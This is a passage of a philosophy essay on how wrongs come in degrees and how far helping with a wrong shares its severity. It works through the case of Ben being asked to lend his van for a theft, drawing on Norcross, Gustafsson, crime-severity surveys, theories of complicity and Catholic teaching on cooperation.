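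Another reply is to grade the person's responsibility instead of the act. Joe Saunders argues in *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* that Kant can't do this, because Kant regards every human action as either entirely free or entirely determined by nature. Frierson (2018) defends Kant in *Another Look at Kant and Degrees of Responsibility*. But even if Frierson is right, degrees of responsibility don't solve Ben's problem. A murderer and a thief who are both calm and well informed are fully responsible for what they do, and Ben still thinks the murder is worse.

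Hope (2022), in *Perfect and Imperfect Duty*, finds that some Kantian duties have degrees of goodness or virtue and others do not. That would help Ben only if the duty not to steal had such degrees. I think the most promising reply is that Kant's test determines only whether an act is wrong, and something else determines how wrong it is. A Kantian might say that murder destroys all of a person's freedom to pursue their own ends, while theft takes away a little of it. This ranking is sensible, but it doesn't follow from Kant's test, so the Kantian would have to add it.

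Sinhababu raises a similar objection to theories that explain wrongness by kinds of act. It is worse to steal a child's favourite stuffed toy than one she hardly notices, and worse to steal food from the starving than from people with plenty. All of these acts are equally thefts, so being theft can't explain why some are worse. Ben therefore needs to say more than "it's theft" to explain how serious Ana's plan is. He can also consider how much the owner would lose and how badly the owner needs it, both of which come in degrees.

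### Can there be a scale without a line?

Ana might go further and argue that if everything that matters comes in degrees, perhaps acts are only better or worse, and nothing marks where "wrong" starts. Norcross's *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* defends this view, called the scalar view, for utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce.

Suppose people have a duty to give 10 per cent of their income to charity. Smith is hesitating between 9 and 10 per cent, and Jones between 11 and 12. In each case the extra 1 per cent is $5,000. Giving the smaller amount would be wrong for Smith but not for Jones. But if you could persuade only one of them to give more, a utilitarian would see no reason to prefer Smith, because the poor would get $5,000 either way. Norcross concludes that the line at 10 per cent has no real importance. He also thinks any line would be arbitrary,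 even one that counts only the best act as right. People attach great importance to winning a race, but they also give medals to the first three finishers, and could have chosen a different number.

Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, answers that ranking acts doesn't rule out a line between right and wrong. A utilitarian can hold that only the best act is right and that some wrong acts are much worse than others. He accepts that, for a utilitarian, the fact that an act is right for Smith gives you no extra reason to persuade him to do it. But it should matter to Smith, because if he gives too little, he goes against reasons that settle what he ought to do. Kagan also says that disagreement about where a line falls doesn't make it arbitrary.

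In reply, Norcross (2025) repeats an example in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*. You wake up with a hangover and remember two decisions from yesterday, each between two options. In the first, the better option was also the best available, and it would produce 10 more units of happiness than the other. In the second, the better option would produce 11 more units than the other, but you had already ruled out a third option that was better still. You know that you chose the better option in only one of the decisions, but you can't remember which. Norcross thinks that if you are a utilitarian, you should hope it was the second, even though this would mean that you did the right thing in neither.

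The example is persuasive about someone who cares only about results, so it is a problem for Ben only if he is such a person. Norcross himself says that his argument against thresholds does not carry over easily to most deontological duties. There is a clear difference between keeping a promise and not keeping it, however similar the two acts are in other ways. There is also a clear difference between taking something with the neighbour's agreement and taking it without, even though the value of what Ana takes can rise penny by penny.

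Suppose Norcross is right anyway. Ben would have to stop saying that he *must* refuse, because on the scalar view nothing is morally required. But he could still say that refusing is better than lending the van, if it is, and that he therefore has more reason to refuse. Norcross compares this with choosing food, where judging that cauliflower is better for you than pizza can guide your choice without any rule against pizza. The scalar view also gives Ana no reason for Ben to hand over the keys. She could not argue that a small enough theft is permissible, because if no act is forbidden, no act is permitted either.

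### Tall buildings and drowning children

Few people could give up the words "right" and "wrong" altogether, and scalar theorists have tried to explain how these words could still be useful. Sinhababu compares them with "tall". Whether a building is tall depends only on its height, but how high it must be to count as tall depends on what we compare it with. A seven-storey building is tall in a town where nothing else has more than three storeys, but not in midtown Manhattan. Likewise, a man who gives 40 per cent of his income to charity seems to act rightly when we compare him with most people. But if we consider only his choice between giving 40 and 50 per cent, we may be inclined to say that 50 is the right amount.

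Norcross now offers an account of this sort. An act counts as right if it is at least as good as the "appropriate alternative", which the conversation determines. He imagines two admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand discussing her books beside a shallow pond where children are drowning. In their conversation, the standard might be so low that one of them speaks truly when he says that it is permissible to go on talking. Norcross stresses that this doesn't excuse them, because it would still have been much better to save the children, and to have had a conversation with a higher standard.

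This could explain why Ana's comparison with murder and slavery is somewhat persuasive. By bringing them up, she lowers the standard, and a stolen drill hardly seems wrong next to slavery. If Norcross is right, she might even make the sentence "taking the tools isn't wrong" true for the length of the conversation. But she would have changed only what the word "wrong" refers to. The neighbour would still lose the tools, and Ben would have the same reasons to refuse. He can raise the standard again by mentioning Ana's actual alternative, which is to leave the tools in the shed.

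This might be an objection to the account. We accept that a building can stop counting as tall when we start talking about Manhattan, but we don't normally think that people can make a theft permissible by changing the subject. Sinhababu is more willing than Norcross to say that an act really is right or wrong, but his comparison with "tall" faces the same difficulty.

### Partly wrong and slightly wrong

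Another view is that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. Peterson calls this the gradualist hypothesis in *Ethics in the Gray Area* and suggests that some abortions may be examples. The hypothesis goes further than ranking wrongs, because it denies that every act is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

An act can be a minor wrong without being partly right, so Ben can agree that Ana's theft is not very serious without placing it in this grey area. Taking the neighbour's tools without consent, for her own profit, has almost nothing in its favour. Ana would have a better case for the grey area if she used the money to pay the plumber, because a real duty would then count in favour of the theft. Even then, a partly wrong act is a poor choice when an entirely right one is available, and Ana could still look for an honest way to pay.

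Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, keeps both a scale and an exact starting point. He assumes that the value of an act depends on its consequences. If every option is easy, the wrongness of an act is the difference between its value and the value of the best option:

W(x) = the largest value of V(y) − V(x), for any available act y.

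Here W is wrongness, V is the value of an act's consequences, and x is the act we are judging. If the options have values of 100, 99 and 0, their wrongness is 0, 1 and 100. The best act always scores zero, and every act with worse consequences scores above zero.

Gustafsson then allows for difficulty, because passing up a better act seems worse when that act would have been easy. He measures how easily people can bring themselves to choose an act, from 0 for impossible to 1 for no difficulty. With two options, we multiply the difference in value by the easiness of the better option. With more, we work upwards from the act we are judging and multiply each improvement in value by the easiness of the easiest act that achieves at least that much.

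We can try this on Ben with some invented numbers.

| Ben's option | Value | Easiness | Wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk Ana out of the theft | 100 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Refuse and do nothing more | 90 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Lend the van | 50 | 1 | 40 |

The best option is talking Ana out of it, which has an easiness of 0.4. Refusing falls 10 short of that, so the wrongness of refusing is 10 × 0.4 = 4. Lending the van falls 40 short of refusing, which has an easiness of 0.9, and a further 10 short of talking Ana out of it, so its wrongness is 40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4 = 40. The easiness of lending the van doesn't affect its score. Gustafsson argues that two acts with equally good consequences should be equally wrong, even if one of them took more effort.

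Given these numbers, the formula supports Ben against Ana, but it also makes his refusal slightly wrong. Many people will think he has done enough by keeping his keys. Gustafsson draws an exact line between right and wrong and gives a reason for it, but the line is exact because he treats everything short of the best as wrong to some degree. Ben could accept the ranking and draw the line lower, but he would then need a different reason for where he draws it.

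### Is a vague line arbitrary?

People can't always tell where Ross's line falls. Ana may object that a line nobody can find is no better than one Ben made up.

Peterson discusses Tom Dougherty's example of a noisy party. The noise is clearly not wrong at 8 pm and clearly wrong at 3 am, but at midnight it may be neither. The lack of an exact minute at which the party becomes wrong does not excuse loud music at 3 am. The vagueness is a problem only for the cases in the middle. Dougherty suggests that people can sometimes settle these cases by convention. If all the residents come to accept parties until midnight, and everyone knows this, such parties become acceptable.

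A line is arbitrary when nothing about the cases explains why it falls roughly where it does. A line can have this fault without being vague, and vice versa. A shop that refuses returns after 5.17 on Tuesdays for no reason has drawn an exact but arbitrary line. The line between acceptable and unacceptable noise is vague, but it falls late in the evening for a good reason, since people need to sleep.

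Ben's line is like the one about noise. He doesn't mind the screw because the neighbour almost certainly wouldn't mind either, which is how Aquinas explained the needle. The more Ana takes, the less plausible it is that the neighbour would let her have it, and the more he loses if he wouldn't. There may be no fact about whether a handful of screws is too many. If Ben had to decide about the handful, he might have to pick a somewhat arbitrary limit, but £500 worth of tools is far above any reasonable one.

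Vagueness is more awkward for Hurka's mixed view, on which severity can jump when an act crosses the line into wrongness. It is odd for so much to depend on a point that nobody can locate. But the size of the jump depends on the strength of the violated duty, so it should be much smaller for a petty theft than for a killing. And Ana's theft is not close enough to the line for the jump to matter.

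### Do people agree about severity?

So far Ben has relied on his own sense of how serious wrongs are. If other people ranked them quite differently, Ana might suspect he was only reporting his tastes. Researchers have asked people to rate how serious crimes are. Crimes and wrongs are not quite the same, but many of the crimes rated were also clear moral wrongs.

*National Survey of Crime Severity* (Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues, 1985) reports in full the largest study here, a US government survey from 1977. Respondents rated the severity of crimes in 204 short descriptions. They could give any number, however large, so someone who thought one crime fifty times as serious as another could say so. The researchers calculated geometric means, which limit the effect of a few enormous answers. If three people answer 10, 10 and 10,000, the ordinary average is 3,340, but the geometric mean is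 100.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics published scores for the full set of crimes. According to the Mises Institute, an American libertarian organisation, 60,000 people took part and each rated 25 of the crimes. It lists these scores among others:

| Crime | Score |
|---|---|
| Trespassing in the backyard of a private home | 0.6 |
| Shoving someone, with no medical treatment needed | 1.5 |
| Breaking into a building and stealing $10 worth of property | 3.2 |
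| Snatching a handbag containing $10 in the street | 4.9 |
| Beating someone with fists, so that they need a doctor | 6.2 |

The break-in is the closest of these to Ana's plan, though she wants to take far more than $10 worth. The scores suggest that people care about more than money. Snatching the handbag gets the thief the same $10 as the burglary but scores about one and a half times as high, presumably because the thief confronts his victim. Aquinas likewise thought robbery more serious than theft. But an average can hide disagreement. If half the respondents thought a crime trivial and the other half thought it terrible, its score would fall between the two views.

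In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban argue that people share detailed intuitions about the "core" of wrongdoing, by which they mean physical aggression, taking things without consent, and deception in transactions. They found a high level of agreement on 24 crime scenarios. They also conclude from the available studies that these intuitions are shared across demographic groups and cultures.

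The agreement is about how wrongs rank. Robinson, in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, explains that people can agree on which of two offenders is more blameworthy without choosing the same sentence for a crime. Two people could both rank murder above theft even if one would give the thief a week in prison and the murderer ten years, and the other would give them a year and life.

In *A Core of Agreement* (2010), Braman, Kahan and Hoffman dispute how much this shows. They accept that people everywhere use much the same mental mechanisms to judge wrongdoing, but argue that the resulting judgements vary significantly between cultural groups. They also quote an explanation by Robinson, Kurzban and Owen Jones that the researchers built the 24 scenarios only from principles they already knew to be "deeply embedded intuitions of near unanimity".

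This is a fair criticism of any claim that people agree about wrongs in general, because high agreement is not surprising if researchers choose scenarios that people will agree about. The study still shows that such scenarios exist, and that people can put two dozen of them in much the same order. In *Intuitions of Punishment*, Jones and Kurzban reply that their account gives culture and variation a role alongside evolution.

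Later work gives some support to both sides. Robinson describes two further studies that were meant to find the limits of agreement about core wrongs but found none, though he thinks there must be some. But *Disagreements about Justice* (2013) presents two studies in which the high agreement broke down as the cases moved away from the core.

Ana's plan is well inside the core, since she would take the tools without consent. Ben's ranking of theft below murder is therefore about as widely shared as a moral comparison can be. That agreement doesn't prove the ranking is correct, because many people have agreed on moral mistakes before. It also doesn't settle where wrongness begins. Two people could put all 24 scenarios in the same order and still disagree about whether taking a handful of screws is wrong.

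## Does helping with a wrong share in its severity?

These measures all apply to what Ana does, but Ben would only lend her a van. A café does nothing wrong by selling a burglar breakfast, so Ben needs to explain what connects his loan to her theft. He also needs to know how much of the theft's severity passes to the loan. Lending the van is as bad as stealing if all of it does, but if none does, how theft compares with murder doesn't affect what he should do.

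### Acting through someone else

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, starts from the fact that people's actions include contributing to what other people do. If Ben helps Ana, each answers for their own actions, and Ben's include helping her. On this account, a principal does wrong directly, while an accomplice does wrong by causally contributing to the principal's wrong. Gardner denies that there is any other way to be complicit.

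Ana might say that her duty not to steal is her own business. Gardner answers this with the example of his own promise to submit a paper for publication. Only he could keep that promise, but it doesn't follow that only he should care whether he kept it. Other people might have reason to remind or help him. Similarly, only Ana can fulfil her duty not to take the tools, but Ben can still have a reason to care whether she takes them.

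Philosophers disagree about how strong such reasons are. Some think people should care more about avoiding their own wrongs than about other people's. Gardner is more sympathetic to the view that everyone should care equally about all wrongs, whoever commits them. This seems to make Ben an accomplice for merely failing to stop Ana, and Gardner accepts that failing to prevent a wrong can sometimes be complicity. But he points out that stepping in is usually more burdensome and less effective than refusing to help, and that people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than anyone else's. So Ben can keep his keys without having to guard the shed all night.

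Gardner also explains why an accomplice's wrong differs from the principal's. Someone who pays a hitman brings about a killing, but the hitman is the killer. Saying that the client did the killing would leave out the hitman's own responsibility for it. Similarly, by lending the van, Ben would commit a different wrong from Ana's theft, and his need not be as severe.

One of Gardner's examples is very close to Ben's case. Someone lends a burglar tools for breaking into a house, though the burglar would have got in without them. Gardner agrees with English law that the lender is an accomplice, provided that the tools actually helped. If they didn't, the lender only tried to help. That may still be wrong, but it is no more complicity than attempted murder is murder. So if Ben's van won't start and Ana uses her own car, Ben is not complicit in the theft. (Whether it matters that Ana could have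 borrowed someone else's van is a separate question.)

This condition matters more after the theft than before it. When Ana asks for the keys, Ben expects the van to start. If he shouldn't help her, he shouldn't try to help her either, and he can't excuse himself in advance by hoping that the van won't start.

### The bombing of Dresden

Christopher Kutz thinks people can be complicit without making any difference. His main example in his book *Complicity* is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk he gave, about 8,000 men flew in 1,000 planes, and the firestorm killed perhaps 35,000 civilians without bringing victory any closer. If 999 planes had flown, just as many people would have died. Each airman could therefore say that he made no difference and had no control over the outcome. If people are responsible only for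 the difference they make, none of the airmen is responsible for the deaths.

Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, concludes that a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference his own part made. Kutz adds that this is only a threshold, and that the appropriate response still depends on who the participants are and their relationship to the victims. The blog post, for instance, rejects calling each airman a murderer, but argues that an airman should feel a regret that someone at home in Iowa need not feel.

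Dresden is a less clear counterexample to Gardner than it looks, because an event can contribute to a result that would have happened without it. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, gives the example of a committee whose three members all vote for the same candidate for chair. Each vote is a cause of her election, even though she would have won without it. By Kaiserman's definition, events jointly cause a result if together they are enough for it in the circumstances and no smaller group of them would be. Any two of the votes meet this condition, so each vote is part of a joint cause.

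The same reasoning applies to the planes. Suppose any 900 of them would have been enough to cause the firestorm, but 899 would not. Every plane then belongs to some group of 900 in which it was needed, so every crew that dropped its bombs contributed to the deaths, and Gardner can call all of them complicit.

A better test is a crew whose bomb doors jam, so they fly to Dresden and back without dropping any bombs or helping anyone else drop theirs. Kutz can hold them accountable for the firestorm because they intentionally took part in the raid. Gardner has to say they tried to contribute and failed. Either answer gives them something to regret, and it is hard to see which describes it better. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, thinks causal accounts can explain the standard cases of complicity but cannot explain a few others.

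Intentional participation may also be too narrow a test. It clearly covers a lookout who means to do his part in a burglary. But suppose Ben hands over the keys without caring whether Ana gets the tools. He knows he is helping with a theft, though he may not think of himself as taking part in one. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extends Kutz's principle to people who participate knowingly, whether or not they succeed in contributing. Under this extended principle, Ben is complicit just as the lookout is.

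If the van starts and Ben knows what it is for, he is complicit on Gardner's and Lawson's accounts. He is probably complicit on Kutz's too, unless his indifference means he isn't a participant.

### The servant and the ladder

Catholic theologians have long asked how a helper's will must relate to the will of the person he helps. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion, known as Proposition 51, that a servant who knowingly helps his master "violate a virgin" does not sin mortally if he acts for fear of some notable harm, such as ill treatment, dismissal or angry looks. The servant in the proposition lets his master climb on his shoulders to get through a window, and often helps by carrying a ladder or opening a gate.

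Flannery, in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, points out that the servant may help only out of fear, without wanting the woman to come to any harm. So the condemnation suggests that people can sin gravely by helping with something they don't want to happen. But it leaves open whether a worse threat would excuse the servant, because someone could reject the proposition simply for treating angry looks as an excuse.

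Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian whom Catholic writers still cite on this subject, distinguished formal from material cooperation. Formal cooperation "contributes to the bad will of the other" and is always sinful. In material cooperation, the helper contributes only to the other person's bad action and does not intend the wrong, so helping can be permissible if there is a proportionate reason.

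Many later writers say that a helper cooperates formally only if he shares the principal's aim. Flannery argues that Liguori did not think so. Liguori discusses another frightened servant, who writes or carries love letters to his master's mistress. Liguori says this is never permissible, because it fosters the master's desire and is therefore formal cooperation. But the servant may not care about the affair, so he may not share his master's aim.

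Flannery argues that a wrongdoer's will shapes his final aim and also gives a purpose to his preparations and the help he receives. Flannery's example is abortion, which he considers wrong. A medical student who opposes abortion but hands over the instruments for fear of failing an internship cooperates formally, because that work makes sense only as part of the operation. A receptionist who keeps visitors out of the room, as he would during any operation, may cooperate only materially.

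Flannery admits that Liguori's own examples don't fit this reading perfectly. Liguori also says that holding a ladder for a thief is an "indifferent" act, one that can be right or wrong depending on its purpose, and that another person's wickedness cannot make an indifferent act intrinsically evil. If so, it is unclear why delivering a letter should be any different, or how a reluctant servant with a ladder could cooperate formally unless he shared his master's aim. Some of Liguori's successors accepted that he could not. Flannery thinks it better to give up the idea of indifferent acts and follow Aquinas, who held that the circumstances of a voluntary act always make it either good or bad.

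In *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*, Watt (2021) looks at what the helper intends the other person to choose. Watt imagines a spy who arranges for an enemy soldier to find a lever, hoping to distract him. The soldier wrongly believes that pulling it will release gas and kill civilians, but he likes pulling levers and doesn't care who dies. The spy wants him to pull it, knowing that nobody will be hurt. Watt calls this formal cooperation, even though neither of them aims at any deaths, because the spy intends the soldier to make a choice that is wrong given what the soldier believes.

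The example is a persuasive objection to the narrow definition, since the spy does seem to be using the soldier's wickedness. If formal cooperation is always wrong, the spy must also be acting wrongly, which is less clear. He saves lives and harms nobody, and some readers will conclude that intending another person's wrong choice is not always forbidden. Watt also notes that Pope John Paul II's 1995 definition mentions both direct participation in a wrong and sharing the wrongdoer's intention, but does not make clear how much of the intention a helper must share.

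The dispute affects how we classify Ben's loan. If he takes a share of the money from the tools, he shares Ana's aim and cooperates formally on anyone's definition. If he disapproves but lends her the van to avoid a quarrel, the narrow definition counts this as only material cooperation. Watt would ask whether Ben intends Ana to steal, and Ben may intend only that she stop pestering him. Flannery's reading more readily counts the loan as formal cooperation, because Ana asked for the van for this errand and Ben would be lending it for that purpose. He would be more like the receptionist if Ana borrowed the van every Saturday and happened to use it for a theft.

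Even if Ben's help were only material, that alone would not justify it. Watt, who also thinks abortion is wrong, says a taxi driver should not take a woman to an abortion clinic simply to earn the fare, even if the driver doesn't intend her to have the abortion. On this view, Ben too would need a good enough reason for helping.

The distinction sorts help into kinds but doesn't measure how grave it is. In this tradition, formal cooperation is always wrong, whether the principal is planning a murder or a petty theft. But theft and murder are both wrong without being equally grave, and the same may be true of formal cooperation in them. To compare the two kinds of cooperation, Ben needs a way to combine the severity of Ana's wrong with facts about his own part in it.

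### A formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, propose that blame for an act of complicity depends on four things:

- how bad the principal's wrong is
- how responsible the helper is for contributing
- how much the helper contributes, or might contribute
- how far the helper shares the principal's purpose

A helper is to blame for complicity only if he acts voluntarily and knows, or could and should have known, both that he is contributing and that what he is contributing to is wrong. He does not have to share the principal wrongdoer's purpose, although sharing it makes him worse. The size of his contribution depends on such things as how essential it was, how close it came to the wrong, and whether he could have reversed it.

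Lepora and Goodin illustrate how the badness of a wrong affects the badness of contributing to it with a scientist who sells the same essential bomb component to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other uses its bomb against thousands of civilians. If everything else is equal, the second sale is worse. The scientist does the same thing each time, so the difference comes from the wrong each sale contributes to.

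How bad a wrong is differs from how much the principal is to blame for it. In another of Lepora and Goodin's cases, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim does. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame because he acts freely and Jim acts under duress. Lepora and Goodin criticise lawyers for tying the helper's blame directly to the principal's, and instead tie both to the wrong itself. So if Ana had an excuse, such as a mental illness, it would not automatically excuse Ben.

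An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula in arithmetical form:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

This agrees with what the book says about responsibility and purpose. Both halves are zero if responsibility is zero, but the first half can be above zero even when shared purpose is zero, so a helper can be to blame for a wrong he doesn't want.

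We can apply the formula to Ben with invented numbers. The theft has a badness of 10, and a murder would have a badness of 1,000. Responsibility and contribution each range from 0 to 1. The van makes Ana's plan much easier but isn't essential, so we set its contribution to the theft at 0.4 and assume it would contribute as much to the murder.

| What Ben does | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
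|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lends the van freely for the theft | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lends the van freely for a murder | 1 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0 | 400 |
| Lends the van for the theft at gunpoint | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lends the van for the theft and wants it to succeed | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 3 | 7 |
| Lends the van for a murder and wants it to succeed | 1 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 3 | 403 |

Ben is a hundred times less to blame for helping with the theft than for helping with the murder, because the theft is a hundred times less bad. But his blame is still above zero, because multiplying numbers above zero never gives zero. Even if Ana wanted the van for something with a badness of 0.01, such as taking a few screws, he would score 0.004. So Ana can use Ben's ranking to show that he would be much less to blame for helping her than for helping a murderer, but not that he would be blameless. To show that,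 she would have to show that the theft isn't wrong, that he isn't responsible, or that he doesn't contribute.

If Ben helps at gunpoint, he is not responsible and bears no blame, even though the van helps Ana just as much. Coercion can also be partial. If Ana threatened to reveal something embarrassing about him, his responsibility might fall to 0.5 and his blame to 2. Similarly, the servant in Proposition 51 is presumably more responsible if he fears angry looks than if he fears a beating.

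The last two rows of the table are less convincing. Wanting the theft to succeed nearly doubles Ben's blame for helping with it, but wanting the murder to succeed raises his blame by less than 1 per cent. Surely a man who lends his van because he wants the victim dead is much worse than one who lends it out of indifference. The formula misses this difference because it adds shared purpose without multiplying it by badness. Adding it separately also fits poorly with Lepora and Goodin's own claim that the badness of contributing to a wrong derives from the badness of the wrong.

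One could repair the formula by multiplying both parts by badness:

blame = responsibility × badness × (contribution + shared purpose)

With a shared purpose of 0.3, Ben's blame rises from 4 to 7 for the theft and from 400 to 700 for the murder. If Ben doesn't share Ana's purpose, his blame doesn't change, so the main result does not depend on which version we choose.

Helping can score above zero without being wrong all things considered. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity is wrong in itself but may still be right on balance. Their main example is the refugee camps set up after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Armed groups that had carried out the genocide controlled the camps, hid behind the refugees and diverted aid to themselves. Aid organisations knew, or should have known, that they were strengthening these groups. Lepora and Goodin count the organisations as complicit, but think they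 were right to provide medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic.

The benefit to the refugees was large enough to outweigh complicity in a terrible wrong. Ana's theft is a much smaller wrong, so a much smaller benefit might outweigh helping with it. But the only benefits here are that she gets some tools that don't belong to her and Ben avoids a quarrel.

### Answering only for one's own contribution

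Kaiserman objects to the idea that a helper is guilty of the principal's wrong. In many legal systems, people who knowingly help with a crime are guilty of that crime, however little they did. An American court ruled that a woman was guilty of theft because she had held a man's baby while he stole cash from a till. Judges can often consider the size of the contribution when sentencing, but in England anyone guilty of murder as a helper must receive a life sentence. Kaiserman also thinks the name of the offence matters, and that it is unjust to convict people of crimes they did not commit.

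He would replace this kind of liability with new offences of contributing to a harm. His main example is a trader who sells a gun to a man she knows is planning a murder, and who doesn't care whether the victim dies. The buyer causes the death and is fully responsible for it. The trader is partially responsible, to a degree that depends partly on how much her sale contributed to the death.

Kaiserman measures contribution by comparing how likely each cause made the result. For a simple version of Ben's case, suppose that the theft has two causes, Ana's determination to steal and Ben's loan. Again the numbers are invented. Given Ana's determination, but leaving open whether Ben lends the van, the theft has a probability of 0.6. Given the loan, but leaving open whether Ana is determined, it has a probability of 0.2. We divide the figure for the loan by the sum of the two:

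Ben's contribution = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25

If Ana's chance of moving the tools without Ben's van were only 0.2 instead of 0.6, Ben's contribution would rise to 0.5. These probabilities would be hard to estimate in real life, so the calculation is more useful for explaining what "a larger contribution" means than for working out anyone's sentence.

This means that Ben would not share in the guilt of Ana's theft, but he would still have to answer for his contribution to the neighbour's loss. His responsibility would be smaller than for a contribution to a death, and smaller still if the van hardly helped. It would disappear only if he contributed nothing, did not act freely or was not at fault. On this point, Kaiserman's view has the same result as Lepora and Goodin's formula.

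The two views differ more over principals who do no wrong. In one of Kaiserman's cases, a man hands someone a gun, falsely tells him it contains only blanks, and encourages him to fire it at a woman to frighten her. She dies. The shooter didn't mean to hurt her, so he has not committed murder, and the man who deceived him cannot be an accomplice to one. But the deceiver seems more to blame than the gun trader.

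Ben could do something similar by telling Ana that the neighbour had said she could have the tools. If she believed him and took them, she would not be stealing, but the neighbour would still lose the tools and Ben would be to blame. Kaiserman's view easily explains why Ben is to blame, because Kaiserman looks at the harm instead of the principal's guilt. Lepora and Goodin can say that taking the tools still wrongs the neighbour, even though Ana isn't to blame for it. If we describe the wrong this way, the two views are similar.

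Kaiserman goes further and says that, other things being equal, it makes no moral difference whether a contribution passes through another person's choice. He compares helpers with two people who independently sabotage the same car, one by cutting the brakes and the other by disconnecting the steering wheel. Either act alone would have been harmless, but together they kill the driver. Each saboteur is partially responsible for the death, though neither helped the other.

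This leaves out part of what concerned the Catholic writers. Ben might object to helping Ana's plan as well as to the neighbour's loss. But attending only to the relationship between Ana and Ben risks overlooking the neighbour. Flannery complains that theologians who write about cooperation often forget the victim, whereas Aquinas asked who had suffered an injustice and who should repay them. The neighbour's loss gives Ben a good reason to refuse, whatever he thinks about avoiding complicity.

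Kaiserman points out that two people can both be fully responsible for the same harm, so Ben's help would not make Ana any less to blame for the theft. People don't always judge this way. LMU, a university in Munich, describes a series of experiments in which hundreds of people favoured a lighter punishment for someone who had committed a wrong with others than for someone who had committed a similar wrong alone.

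### What people think accomplices deserve

In *Justice, Liability, and Blame*, Robinson and Darley (1995) asked people how they would punish helpers who had contributed more or less to a killing. In most of their scenarios, an unhappily married woman shoots her husband dead with a friend's help. Participants scored the wife and the friend separately on a scale where 0 meant guilty but not punished, 4 six months in prison, 6 three years, 9 thirty years and 10 life. The reported statistics imply that 34 people took part.

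| What the friend did | Friend's score | Wife's score |
|---|---|---|
| Only thought of helping | 0.00 | 10.15 |
| Tried to help but failed | 1.15 | 10.15 |
| Encouraged her | 4.15 | 9.59 |
| Told her where to buy a gun | 6.15 | 10.03 |
| Gave her his gun | 9.18 | 10.12 |
| Gave her a gun and taught her to shoot | 9.32 | 10.06 |
| Planned the killing for her | 9.18 | 9.97 |

The friend's punishment rises as he helps more, until he gives the wife the gun, and then levels off at about thirty years. It stays below hers even when he plans the killing. This fits Lepora and Goodin's view that complicity comes in degrees. It fits less well with the law, which usually makes an accomplice guilty of the full offence.

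The scores for failed help support Gardner. When the friend set out to bring the wife a gun but she had already shot her husband, 68 per cent of participants assigned the friend no criminal liability. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft criminal code, would treat him as an accomplice to the killing simply for trying to help.

Participants also took account of what the wife did. If she shot at her husband and missed, the score fell from 6.15 to 4.88 for a friend who had told her where to buy the gun, and from 9.32 to 7.29 for a friend who had supplied the gun and taught her to use it. The friend had given the same help in each pair of cases, so the difference came from the result. This is roughly what we would expect if people think a helper shares in the severity of the principal's wrong.

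One scenario did not fit the pattern. When the friend warned the wife that her husband was about to leave town, participants said the friend had helped her substantially, but they scored him at only 5.44. Robinson and Darley suspected that some other factor was affecting people's judgements, but they did not know what it was. Perhaps passing on news seems more innocent than handing over a weapon, even when it helps as much.

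Lending a gun is the closest of these acts to lending a van, but we can't apply the scores directly to Ben because every scenario concerned a killing. People might punish a helper almost as severely as the principal when someone dies, and be more lenient when someone loses £500 worth of tools. Since the sample was small, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values.

A helper can deserve a heavy sentence without having committed the principal's crime. Kaiserman cites a report on public attitudes in England in which nearly 80 per cent of people thought it inappropriate to charge someone with murder for helping or encouraging a killer. Some of them may have wanted lighter punishment, but others may have objected only to the word "murder". Similarly, Ben can think it would be wrong to lend Ana the van without thinking that it would make him a thief.

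## How serious must a wrong be before one should refuse to help?

If Ben lent the van, he would be partly responsible for the neighbour's loss. Ana can accept this and still say that he is overreacting, because theft is a small wrong, helping with it is a smaller one, and he refuses her just as he would refuse someone who wanted help with a murder.

But a refusal is not a punishment. A fine needs a serious enough offence to justify it because it takes money from someone who was entitled to keep it. Ben's refusal takes nothing from Ana, who had no claim on the van and is no worse off than before she asked. Since he may refuse for a trivial reason, a £500 theft is certainly reason enough. Things would be different if she needed a lift to hospital, or if he owed her a service, as doctors owe their patients and lawyers their clients.

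Ben also doesn't treat Ana quite as he would treat a murderer. He can turn her down with a joke and have lunch with her the next day, whereas he would ring the police about a murderer. Although in either case he can only lend the van or keep it, he should be willing to give up much more to avoid helping with a murder. This fits Hurka's principle that more serious wrongs call for stronger responses.

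So a small wrong is easily enough to make refusing permissible. It is harder to say when Ben *must* refuse, because that depends partly on what he would lose by refusing.

### The proportionate reason test

Liguori proposed a test for material cooperation, in which the helper contributes to a wrong without sharing the bad will behind it. Grisez (1997), in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, finds three conditions in the test: the helper's act must be good or indifferent apart from the help it gives, his reason for acting must be morally acceptable, and that reason must be proportionate to the gravity of the other person's sin and to the closeness of the help. Thomas Kopfensteiner reports in the Jesuit magazine *America* that the theologian Henry Davis thought no principle in moral theology was harder to apply.

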